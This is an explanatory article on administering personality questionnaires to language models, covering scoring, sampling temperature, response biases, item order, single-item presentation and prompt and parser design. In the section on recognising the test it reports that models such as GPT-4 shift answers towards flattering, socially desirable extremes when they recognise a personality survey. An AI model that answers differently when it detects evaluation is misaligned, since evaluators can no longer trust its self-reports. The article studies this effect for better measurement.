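# Giving Personality Questionnaires to Language Models: Single-Item Presentation, Option Order and Position Bias

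## What a personality questionnaire asks of a language model

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, and the person filling it in rates how well each one describes them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for a few broad traits, such as extraversion. Since 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have published the scores as descriptions of the models. *Humanizing LLMs*, a survey of this research by Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), opens with a page of "psychological IDs" that list Mistral's models as high in Openness and Meta's Llama models as moderate, though it also reports that results vary a good deal across tasks and settings.

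People want such scores for three practical reasons. Developers deliberately shape how a model comes across, and users form expectations about it. Safety assessors want to know whether a model leans towards risky or harmful choices. Social scientists have begun using models as stand-ins for human participants and need to know what sort of participant they have. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) list these uses in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, but argue that the published profiles mostly cannot support them.

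### Items, keys and trait scores

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item. The respondent answers each item on a Likert scale, an ordered set of usually five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Most personality questionnaires given to language models measure the Big Five: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace these traits to a 1936 study by Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert, who searched an English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 words that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Later researchers shortened the list and looked for words that people tend to apply together, such as "talkative" and "energetic". They repeatedly found five clusters, both when people rated themselves and when their peers rated them. The five are called "Big" because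 each covers many narrower characteristics. They summarise how people differ from one another, and it is an open question whether models differ along the same lines.

Items point in two directions. Agreement with "Worries a lot" indicates more Neuroticism, which makes the item forward-keyed. Agreement with "Remains calm in tense situations" indicates less of it, so that item is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer turns the reverse-keyed answers round. On a five-point scale the rescored answer is 6 minus the original: a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays where it is. The trait score is the mean of a trait's answers after this step:

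trait score = (sum of forward-keyed answers + sum of (6 − answer) over reverse-keyed items) ÷ number of items

Some instructions, such as those on the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, use the sum instead of the mean, which ranks respondents in the same order.

### The two inventories

The questionnaire on that page, the BFI-44, has 44 items. Each is a short phrase that completes the stem "I see myself as someone who...", and answers run from 1, "Disagree strongly", to 5, "Agree strongly". John and Srivastava explain that its makers wanted a brief questionnaire and chose phrases because people answer single adjectives less consistently. According to the scoring key in the *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, 16 of the items are reverse-keyed, and they are spread unevenly across the traits. The table gives the counts for each trait, with descriptions based on Huang, Wang and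 colleagues (2023), *Who is ChatGPT?*. Its last column shows the score of a respondent who answers 5 to every item without reading it.

| Trait | A high score indicates | Items (reverse-keyed) | Trait score if every answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | creativity, willingness to try new things | 10 (2) | 4.20 |
| Conscientiousness | organisation, dependability | 9 (4) | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | sociability, energy from company | 8 (3) | 3.50 |
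| Agreeableness | compassion, cooperativeness | 9 (4) | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | proneness to anxiety, anger and low mood | 8 (3) | 3.50 |

If half of each trait's items were reverse-keyed, this respondent would score exactly 3, the midpoint, on every trait. Because the items aren't balanced this way, the same uninformative answers produce rather high Openness and middling Agreeableness scores, which a reader could easily mistake for a real personality profile.

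The IPIP-NEO-300 is longer and has a more even split between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Its items come from the International Personality Item Pool, a collection of more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy or edit without permission. Each Big Five trait has 60 items, ten for each of six narrower facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, describes how Lewis Goldberg and colleagues assembled it. They correlated the answers to 1,252 candidate items with the facet scores of an established commercial inventory, the NEO PI-R, and started each facet with the five items that had the highest positive correlations and the five that had the highest negative ones. They then dropped near-duplicates and items that lowered the scale's consistency, and they accepted an uneven split where items keyed in one direction worked much better. The Neuroticism scale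 has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items.

Many studies of models use a 120-item version of the inventory. When Johnson shortened it, he put internal consistency ahead of balance between forward- and reverse-keyed items. All four Anxiety items in this version ("Worry about things", "Fear for the worst", "Am afraid of many things", "Get stressed out easily") are forward-keyed, so a respondent who agrees with everything gets the maximum Anxiety score.

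### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text, called its context, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) writes this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. Software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

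At some point the next token is the answer to the item. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.60, "4" 0.30 and "3" 0.10. The answer the experimenter sees depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer is 5. Even then, the same prompt can occasionally produce a different answer because, as Anthropic warns, commercial services are not fully deterministic at temperature zero.

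Researchers currently use both settings. Meyer and colleagues ran 56 models at temperature zero to remove sampling noise. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put every item to each model 30 times at temperature 1.0 and averaged the responses. For the seven models that expose their token probabilities, these averages agreed almost perfectly (r = .999) with scores computed from the probabilities. Repeated sampling therefore recovers the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 in the example above, which a single run at temperature zero discards.

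Everything in the context can affect these probabilities, including the system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's text), the wording of the scale, the order of the options, and any earlier items and answers in the same conversation. Changing any of these gives the model a different input, even if a person would consider the question the same.

A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions paired with suitable responses and will normally answer a question. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tried base models and found that they tended to add more questions to the questionnaire, which is a sensible way to continue the text but is useless as a rating. Most studies now use instruction-tuned models.

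### Four other routes to a 5

Take the reverse-keyed item "Remains calm in tense situations" and a current prompt for the BFI-44, from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). The system prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a personality study and lists the scale from "1 = Disagree strongly" up to "5 = Agree strongly". It requires a bare integer in JSON, a machine-readable format, and forbids any explanation or mention of being an AI. With the probabilities supposed above, the model at temperature zero returns 5. The scorer rescores it to 1, and the 1 goes into the mean of the eight Neuroticism items. (Averaging many draws at temperature 1 would give about 4.5, and so 1.5 after rescoring.)

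The obvious reading is that the model has described itself as calm. But four biases could each have produced the same 5:

- Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and here 5 comes last.
- Identifier bias is a tendency to choose an option because of the letter or number attached to it, and the token "5" may simply be a likely one.
- Directional response bias is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says (yea-saying, or agreeing with everything, is the best-known case), and 5 is the agreeing end.
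- Social desirability bias is a tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good, and it looks good to stay calm.

A single answer is not enough to separate these biases. A second item, "Worries a lot", helps a little because its flattering answer is 1, while the other three biases still favour 5. Listing "Agree strongly" first without renumbering it changes its position but not the direction or the flattering answer.

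### The first prompts

The studies that began the practice did not compare option orders. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, built a multiple-choice test mainly from International Personality Item Pool statements. Their template turned each statement into a sentence beginning "You" and offered five options, from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate". The models answered the items one by one at temperature zero. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave two validated questionnaires, one on personality and one on values, to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They reported personality scores similar to those of human samples.

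Gupta and colleagues later compared these two templates with a third, from another 2023 paper by Huang's group, and pointed out that none of the three teams had tried more than one prompt on the same model. The teams also couldn't have chosen the best prompt by accuracy, the usual method, because a question about oneself has no answer key. In Gupta and colleagues' five-point versions, all three templates put agreement first or gave it the lowest number, the opposite of the printed BFI-44. The resulting scores changed with the template and with the option order.

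When a questionnaire is given in only one template, it can be impossible to tell which response bias produced a model's scores. In Jiang and colleagues' paper, BART, a model without instruction tuning, scored 3.83 on Neuroticism, against a human average of 2.80, with a standard deviation of 1.82 across its rescored answers. That is the largest standard deviation possible with a mean of 3.83 on a scale from 1 to 5, so every rescored answer must have been a 1 or a 5. If the 120 items divide evenly, at 24 to a trait, there were seventeen 5s and seven 1s. Those counts match the seventeen forward-keyed and seven reverse-keyed Neuroticism items in Johnson's 120-item inventory, one of the sources for the test. BART almost certainly returned "(A). Very Accurate" every time, and its scores on the other four traits also have the largest possible spread. These results can't identify the bias, because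 (A) was at once the first option, the letter A and the agreeing end of the scale. Jiang and colleagues observed that a model giving one answer throughout would show high variance within a trait, and they counted a score as evidence of personality only if that variance was low.

### Reliability and validity

If BART were given the same test again at temperature zero, it would very probably score 3.83 again. Psychologists call this consistency reliability and distinguish it from validity, which is whether the score measures the trait it is named after.

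Psychologists estimate reliability in two main ways. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same respondents' scores on two occasions. Internal consistency is how strongly answers to a trait's items correlate across respondents. Its usual index, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. In people, the BFI-44 does well on both measures. John and Srivastava report alphas typically between .75 and .90, and test-retest correlations of .80 to .90 over three months. There is separate evidence for its validity, since BFI-44 scores agree with those from other Big Five questionnaires and with ratings by people who know the respondent.

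Evidence that a questionnaire is valid for people does not carry over to language models, and reliability in models is a poor substitute for it. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and obtained five scales with alphas of .93 or more across 25 models. Human raters then judged samples of the same models' writing, and the average correlation between their judgements and the models' scores was .09.

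Response biases can also produce a high Cronbach's alpha. Alpha depends on differences between respondents, and some models in a group may lean towards agreement and others towards disagreement, whatever the item. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the first group will score high on every item and the second group low, so the items will correlate strongly even if no model's answers depend on the trait.

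## Presenting items one at a time

When several items share a context, earlier items and answers can influence the next answer, in addition to the four biases described above. A tester can prevent this by starting a new conversation for every item. This takes more calls and differs from how people fill in questionnaires, and some researchers consider it the wrong test.

### Three ways to ask 44 items

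The quickest way to give a model the BFI-44 is to put the instructions, the rating scale and all 44 items in one prompt. The model replies with 44 numbers, written one after another. When it writes the twentieth, its context contains every item, including the 24 that come later, and the 19 numbers it has already written. Some testers send the items in batches, one batch per prompt, which has the same effect within each batch.

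A tester can instead ask the items in sequence. The first prompt contains the instructions, the scale and one item. After the model answers, the tester's software adds the answer and the next item to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. When the model reaches the twentieth item, the context contains the previous 19 items and their answers, but none of the later items.

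The third procedure gives each item a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains only the instructions, the scale and that item. The software sends 44 separate requests, one per item.

Write s for the instructions and scale, xᵢ for item i, aᵢ for its answer and m for the number of items. The model then draws its answer to item i from these probabilities:

- whole questionnaire in one prompt: P(aᵢ | s, x₁, …, xₘ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)
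- items in sequence: P(aᵢ | s, x₁, a₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
- fresh context: P(aᵢ | s, xᵢ)

Item order, the sequence in which the tester presents the statements, affects what is to the right of the bar in the first two expressions, but the last has nothing to reorder. A tester who sends isolated items in a different order at temperature zero submits the same 44 inputs, so the answers can differ only through the slight randomness of commercial services. If a study reports a larger item-order effect at temperature zero, at least some of its items shared a context.

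### Imitation and consistency

Language models continue patterns, including patterns in their own earlier answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of this effect using the 120-item test that Jiang and colleagues built. At temperature zero, the models chose the neutral option, (C), only two or three times in 120 items. The researchers then changed every earlier answer in the conversation to (C). With this false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose (C) about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

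Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' partial resistance to the planted answers as a sign of intrinsic personality, meaning that the models had some answers of their own. But a model that strongly favours flattering answers would also resist a run of neutral ones, so the experiment measures susceptibility to imitation and provides little evidence about where the remaining answers come from.

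The content of earlier answers can also affect later ones. In most texts, a speaker who has just claimed to remain calm in tense situations is unlikely to then say that they worry a lot. Imitation and consistency therefore predict different answers when the items have opposite keys. After a 5 for "Remains calm in tense situations", imitation makes another 5 more likely for "Worries a lot", whereas consistency makes a 1 more likely.

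Answers become more repeatable when the context includes history. Sandhan and colleagues gave the test to seven models three times, changing one feature of the prompt between runs, and measured the percentage of items that received the same score in all three. The table gives this percentage for isolated items and then for items asked with history.

| Model | Items reworded | Instructions reworded | Options reordered |
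|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72 → 60 | 26 → 21 | 12 → 59 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54 → 85 | 53 → 33 | 45 → 91 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 58 → 65 | 46 → 66 | 37 → 41 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 28 → 65 | 26 → 33 | 24 → 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 → 51 | 39 → 17 | 8 → 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47 → 73 | 13 → 77 | 33 → 36 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 54 → 63 | 43 → 43 | 54 → 67 |

Conversation history raised agreement for all seven models when the options were reordered, and doubled it for GPT-4-Turbo. When the instructions were reworded, it raised agreement for three models and lowered it for three. A model can therefore seem less sensitive to option order in a shared conversation than when it sees each item separately.

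Sandhan and colleagues argue that history helps because earlier question-answer pairs work as examples. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only the most recent pairs, its scores approached the full-history scores as they included more pairs. This explains why answers within one run come to resemble each other, but not fully why three separate runs agree. For that, the runs must also start out alike, or each will settle into its own pattern.

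### Recognising the test

Twenty statements about worrying, tidiness and parties, each with a five-point scale, are almost certainly a personality questionnaire, and people who know they are taking one tend to describe themselves favorably. A single statement about worrying could have many other sources.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models do something similar. They took a 100-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool and varied how many items went into each prompt, from 1 to 20. Every batch began a new session, so no batch could influence another. They ran each condition 30 times. GPT-4's scores moved as follows:

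| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every trait moved towards its socially desirable end. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations, which is enough to make an ordinary respondent look unusually well adjusted. Seven other models shifted in the same direction. Between 1 and 10 items per prompt, their average change ranged from 0.12 points for Llama 2 to 0.71 for GPT-4, with Claude 3 Haiku at 0.22, Claude 3 Opus at 0.41 and Llama 3 at 0.67. Larger and newer models generally shifted more. All of these models date from early 2024 or earlier.

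Increasing the batch size puts more items in view and lengthens the string of numbers the model has already written. Imitation of those numbers is a poor explanation of the result, though, because repeating one number with balanced keys pulls the trait score towards 3, and GPT-4's scores moved away from 3.

Yea-saying doesn't explain the effect well either. Salecha and colleagues made one version of the questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items. If larger batches just made GPT-4 agree more, its trait scores would have moved in opposite directions on the two versions. Instead, they shifted in the desirable direction on both, by 0.76 points with forward-keyed items and 0.37 with reverse-keyed ones. Yea-saying may therefore contribute to the effect, but it can't explain all of it.

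Two further experiments support the recognition explanation. When the researchers showed models five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%, and both had smaller shifts than GPT-4. The second experiment provides stronger evidence. It used one item per prompt and told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. GPT-4's scores moved about as far as they did with five items at once. No other item or answer was in the context, so neither imitation nor consistency could have produced that shift.

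However, recognizing the survey doesn't determine the size of the shift. Claude 3 identified the survey as reliably as GPT-4 did, but both Claude models shifted much less.

The scores in the one-item column are not enough to establish GPT-4's true personality. A moderately sociable respondent would score 3.00 on Extraversion, but so would a model that answers 3 to every item, or one that agrees equally with "talkative" and "quiet". The tester has to look at the answers to individual items to distinguish these cases.

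### Does item order matter?

Shuffling the items can't rule out carry-over, even if the trait scores stay the same. Comparing one order with another won't detect an effect that is the same in all orders, however large it is. Twenty items are recognizable as a personality test in any order, and Salecha and colleagues found that the bias described above differed little between the published order and two kinds of shuffling.

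*CAPE* reports the same pattern at the level of models. Sandhan and colleagues tried a random order, an order grouped by trait, and an order that rotated through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo kept stable profiles across all three, as people do, according to a 2013 study that the paper cites. These two models' profiles also changed the most when items were presented with history instead of in isolation. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were sensitive to item order, especially to grouping by trait.

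The best-known null result comes from a side experiment in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023). The main study covered 2,500 prompt settings, with 17 to 27 BFI items in each prompt. For 100 of those settings, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the items in the original order, in one fixed shuffled order, and in 100 random orders. No comparison of trait means was significant at the 0.05 level, and they concluded that item order does not affect BFI scores.

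The reported figures don't quite support this. Between the original and the random orders, mean Extraversion fell from 4.11 to 3.94 and mean Neuroticism rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Both differences are 0.17, and the standard deviations are all between 0.39 and 0.45, yet the p-values are 0.05 and 0.36. If each arm consisted of 100 scores, as the description suggests, an ordinary t-test on these means and standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.01 for both. So there was probably an order effect, though a small one, about a fifth of the standard deviation among people and considerably smaller than the effect of batch size on GPT-4.

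### PERSIST and the meaning of "without history"

By contrast, the largest study of item order, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), reports that reordering alone "can introduce large shifts" in the measurements. The researchers used their test framework, PERSIST, to give models the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness, in 250 random item orders. The models received the items one at a time, with history, at temperature zero. The published paper doesn't contain the figure of about 20% that circulated with an earlier version.

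It does report how much the answer to an individual item varied across orders. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, a common measure of its size) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3.

How much this variation matters depends on whether the tester wants answers to single items or trait scores. If eight items on a trait each vary this much independently, the trait score has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, but if they all change together, it stays at 0.3. This partly reconciles PERSIST with Huang and colleagues, who compared average trait scores, since answers to single items can change from order to order while the averages hardly change.

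When Tosato and colleagues rewrote items that presuppose a human life, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, the answers varied about as much as before, so odd wording does not explain the instability. Letting models reason in writing before they answered generally increased the variation. The researchers ran the reasoning comparison at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the variation within each condition is sampling noise.

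They also compared runs with and without conversation history. In the runs without history, the model received one item in a single turn, with the full instructions repeated each time. Because each item had a fresh context, shuffling the items at temperature zero would not have changed the answers, so the researchers varied the wording instead, using 100 paraphrases of each item. They therefore measured how much the answers changed with the wording, first in isolation and then with history, not how much item order mattered without history.

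In this comparison, history made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. An earlier workshop abstract, *LLMs and Personalities*, had reported only that history increased variability. A signed-rank test on four models can't produce a p-value near the reported 0.001, so the test must have treated individual items as its observations. The result is therefore solid for those four models but is weak evidence about large models in general. Tosato and colleagues suggest that some of the larger models' consistency may be a ceiling effect. Larger models gave more extreme, more desirable answers, and an answer already at the end of the scale has less room to vary.

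The abstract gives the number of models as 25, but the methods section lists 29. Six of those 29 appear only in the reasoning experiments, so the comparison between runs with and without history uses the other 23.

### Two newer experiments

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) tested how item order affects the answers of a current model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, responding as 1,141 invented Korean residents. Each persona answered all 36 items in one call, three times in a fixed order and once in a random order of its own. The questionnaire covered media use and attitudes to technology, so this is evidence about rating scales in general, not about personality.

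The three fixed runs make the design useful because answers differ between runs at temperature 1.0 anyway, and without repeats a tester can't separate that noise from the effect of order. Up to 14% of personas changed their answer to a given yes/no item between fixed runs, compared with up to 32% under random order. The share who reported watching short-form video rose from 33.4% in the fixed order to 60.1% in random order, against 69.8% in the real survey. The fixed order put this item straight after questions about streaming services and YouTube, which may explain part of the low share in that order.

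The attitude scales, which most resemble personality scales, changed less. Their means rose by 0.05 to 0.30 points on the five-point scale under random order. Kim and Cho think mixing the rating items with yes/no items weakened a tendency to keep giving low ratings. A shift of 0.30 in one direction across thousands of answers would be easy to mistake for a real difference between two groups.

Item order can also affect the correlations between answers. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with various question orders. On Yuan's measures, the Big Five scores degraded by 21% when the order was random. The pattern of correlations within a run degraded by 42% when runs used mismatched orders, and largely recovered when runs used the same order. Yuan concludes that this pattern is not intrinsic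 to the persona. Researchers planning a factor analysis of such answers can make the correlations reproducible by keeping to one item order, but the correlations will still depend on that order.

### What a fresh context removes and leaves

With a fresh context for each item, the model has no earlier answers to imitate or be consistent with, and no neighbouring items from which to infer that a test is under way. Item order also cannot affect the answers. These advantages follow from the design and need no experiment to confirm them, provided the contexts really are fresh. They are not fresh if a chat application remembers previous conversations or a script keeps adding to the same list of messages. A simple check is to run the items at temperature zero in two different orders, which should produce the same answers apart from the service's own randomness.

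A model can still recognize a questionnaire when it sees only one item at a time. The BFI-44 is among the most widely used questionnaires in psychology, and a single item with its stem, "I see myself as someone who...", may be enough to identify it. Often the prompt itself reveals that the model is being tested. In PERSIST, the instructions began "You are participating in a psychological evaluation", with or without conversation history. Naming the survey changed GPT-4's answers, so that sentence could undo much of the benefit of presenting items separately. When Salecha and colleagues presented paraphrased items in batches, the bias was about as large as with the originals.

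Every call also includes the same system prompt, scale and option order. If a model favours the last option, it can do so on all 44 items, and neither the number of items nor repeated runs will average out the error. Presenting items separately also does not remove a model's preference for flattering answers to individual items.

When a tester presents each item in isolation and samples answers at temperature 1, the answers to any two items are independent draws. Grouping the first answer to each item as "run 1" and the second as "run 2" is therefore arbitrary, and the correlations between items across such runs will be close to zero for any model. Cronbach's alpha calculated from such runs is meaningless, because they are not different respondents in the way that different models or assigned personas are.

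### The cost of isolation

Isolation replaces one call with 44, or with 300 for the IPIP-NEO-300. If the tester samples each BFI item 30 times, that makes 1,320 calls. Compared with a sequence, though, isolation is cheap, because a sequence needs just as many calls and each one sends the conversation so far. Suppose the instructions take 150 tokens, an item 10 and an answer 1. The model then reads the following number of tokens in a single pass through the questionnaire:

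| Procedure | BFI-44 | IPIP-NEO-300 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole questionnaire in one prompt | 590 | 3,150 |
| Fresh context for each item | 7,040 | 48,000 |
| Items in sequence with history | about 17,400 | about 541,000 |

Services that store and reuse the repeated part of a prompt reduce the difference in price. The software can also send isolated items all at the same time, while in a sequence it has to wait for each answer before sending the next item.

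The more serious objection is that people don't answer questionnaires this way. They remember their earlier answers and usually know what sort of test they are taking, and published human norms include any effects of that. Comparing those norms with a model's scores on isolated items therefore compares two procedures as well as two kinds of respondent. Giving the model the entire questionnaire at once makes the procedures look more alike, but the experiments above give little reason to think it affects models the way it affects people. In those experiments, GPT-4's scores moved by more than a human standard deviation when more items were presented together.

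### When to use a sequence

Sandhan and colleagues go further and call isolated testing a "Disney World test", an artificial setting that leaves out the conversation history that shapes a model's answers in real use. Their evidence includes a role-play experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo answered the BFI as 32 fictional characters whose traits human annotators had rated. Including the history reduced the average error against the human ratings from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 8.21 for random answers. These gains are small, and they don't show that history improves the measurement of a model with no assigned role, because consistency with earlier answers is a large part of playing a known character.

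To measure how a model's answers change over a conversation, the tester has to question it within one. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students, distinguishes stability between conversations from stability within one, and a model can have the first without the second. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), for example, the simulated patients' scores were very stable over 50 independent runs of an eating-disorder questionnaire, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score every time. But when the experimenters added nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, scores rose over the conversation for four of the five models, which repeating the test in new conversations would not have shown.

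A sequence is also the natural choice when the aim is to reproduce a particular human survey, because the human answers already contain that survey's order effects. The tester should then use the survey's own item order, repeat it to measure noise, and add some random orders to see how much the answers depend on order, much as Kim and Cho did.

For a model in everyday use, a history made up of other questionnaire items is hardly more realistic than no history. Sandhan and colleagues concede that questionnaires may not represent real conversations. A tester who wants to know how a tutoring model comes across after half an hour of algebra can save the transcript of such a lesson, make 44 copies, and add a different BFI item to the end of each. Every answer then reflects the lesson, and no item can influence another.

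## Writing the prompt and reading the answer

When items are presented separately, the rest of the prompt is the same in every call, so a badly chosen instruction or set of option letters can shift the whole profile. A mistake in the program that turns replies into scores can do the same.

### A worked case

Contreras prints the prompts and parsing rules behind the 25-model study so other testers can reuse them. The models answered 240 statements about what language models do, 60 scenarios with four possible responses each, and the 44 BFI items. Each item went into a new conversation. For a statement, the system message told the model to indicate how much it agreed, and added that there were no correct or incorrect answers. The user message contained the statement, then the scale from "1 = Strongly Disagree" to "5 = Strongly Agree", then a request for a JSON object with one key, "answer",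 and an integer value.

With 344 items, 25 models and 30 runs at temperature 1.0, the planned total was 258,000 responses. The actual total was 258,097, because Contreras collected some of DeepSeek R1's answers through two services, which added 97. Of these responses, 257,988 (99.96%) yielded a valid score.

When a call failed or returned an unreadable reply, the software retried until it got a readable one, except where two providers' safety filters kept blocking the request. The 99.96% therefore shows that the data set is nearly complete, but it doesn't measure how often the models followed the format on the first attempt.

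### What goes into the prompt

Small changes to a prompt like this can matter more than changes to the item. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each playing five personas. They wrote or borrowed five equivalent versions of the instruction, the item, the option symbols and the persona description. They then measured how far the answer probabilities moved along the scale between versions, with a move of all the probability from 4 to 5 counting as a distance of 1. The average distance between two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers further than rewording the item did. The experiment included no large commercial models, where the effect may be smaller.

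The instruction can reveal that the model is being tested. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses a template that begins "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire". This kind of announcement made GPT-4's answers more flattering. Contreras's instruction for the 240 statements avoids this, but the one for the BFI mentions "a personality statement". Contreras did not run a controlled comparison of wordings, so the effect of that phrase is unknown.

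The statement can come before or after the scale. If it comes first, as in Contreras, the model has read it before it reaches the answer labels. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (Ishikura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) combined both placements with number or letter labels and both scale directions, which made eight prompts, and averaged the errors over all eight. Averaging guards against depending on one arrangement but doesn't show the effect of placement alone.

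A fully labelled scale has words for every point. An end-labelled scale labels only the two ends, as in a template that Gupta and colleagues tested, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". The model must infer what a 2 means. The tester has no list of options to reorder and can only swap the meanings of the ends. Contreras labelled all five points to match the format used for the BFI-44, so that differences between the two questionnaires could not come from the response format.

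Options also need identifiers, unless the model is to answer with the phrase itself. Numbers are convenient because they can serve as the score, but they carry their own meaning, since a 5 normally means more of something than a 1. Letters avoid this but are still subject to identifier bias. Other symbols may be worse. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, suggests that "X" can introduce bias because people commonly use it to mark wrong answers.

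Presenting the options as bare phrases such as "Very Accurate", without identifiers, removes identifier bias. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), this made all the models' answers independent of option order but heavily concentrated on a single option. If a model picks "Very Accurate" for every item, option order doesn't affect its answers, but they don't measure its personality either.

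The last component is the answer format, which should not include a sample answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 opinion questions. One of their prompts demonstrated the format with a dummy question that ended "Answer: C". With this prompt, C was the most likely option for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Contreras's prompt instead has a placeholder where the integer belongs.

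### Why the scenarios were shuffled and the scale was not

Contreras shuffled the four responses to a scenario on every administration and recorded the order. The paper describes no shuffling of the five-point scale.

Researchers often treat scenarios and Likert items differently because only the Likert options have a natural order. The responses to a scenario are separate courses of action, so they can be reordered without losing anything. The order of the options on a Likert scale helps the respondent see that "Agree" lies between "Neither" and "Strongly Agree". Scrambling them makes the question harder to read as well as changing the positions. Numbering the options makes scrambling more awkward, because either the numbers appear out of order, as in 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, or they no longer rise with agreement.

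But this is an argument against scrambling a Likert scale, not against reversing it, since a scale from "Strongly Agree" down to "Strongly Disagree" is just as orderly. The Pew Research Center warns in its advice on writing survey questions that the order of options can influence people too. Without a reversal, Contreras's 30 repetitions can't reveal a preference for the last option. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, presented the scale in both directions and averaged the results. A later section covers the choice of orders.

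### Getting a number out of the reply

The simplest method is to let the model write freely and have a program find the answer. Contreras's parser looked for the last JSON object with an "answer" key. If there was none, it took the last integer in the valid range, because models sometimes repeat the scale before answering. This rule correctly returns 2 for "On a scale from 1 to 5, I'd say 2" but returns 5 for "I'd say 2 on a scale from 1 to 5". Taking the first integer would fix the second case but break the first. Contreras therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check every parse and correct the mistakes.

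Simple rules do much worse on chatty replies. When Wang and colleagues sorted replies to opinion questions by answer option, string matching was right 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies.

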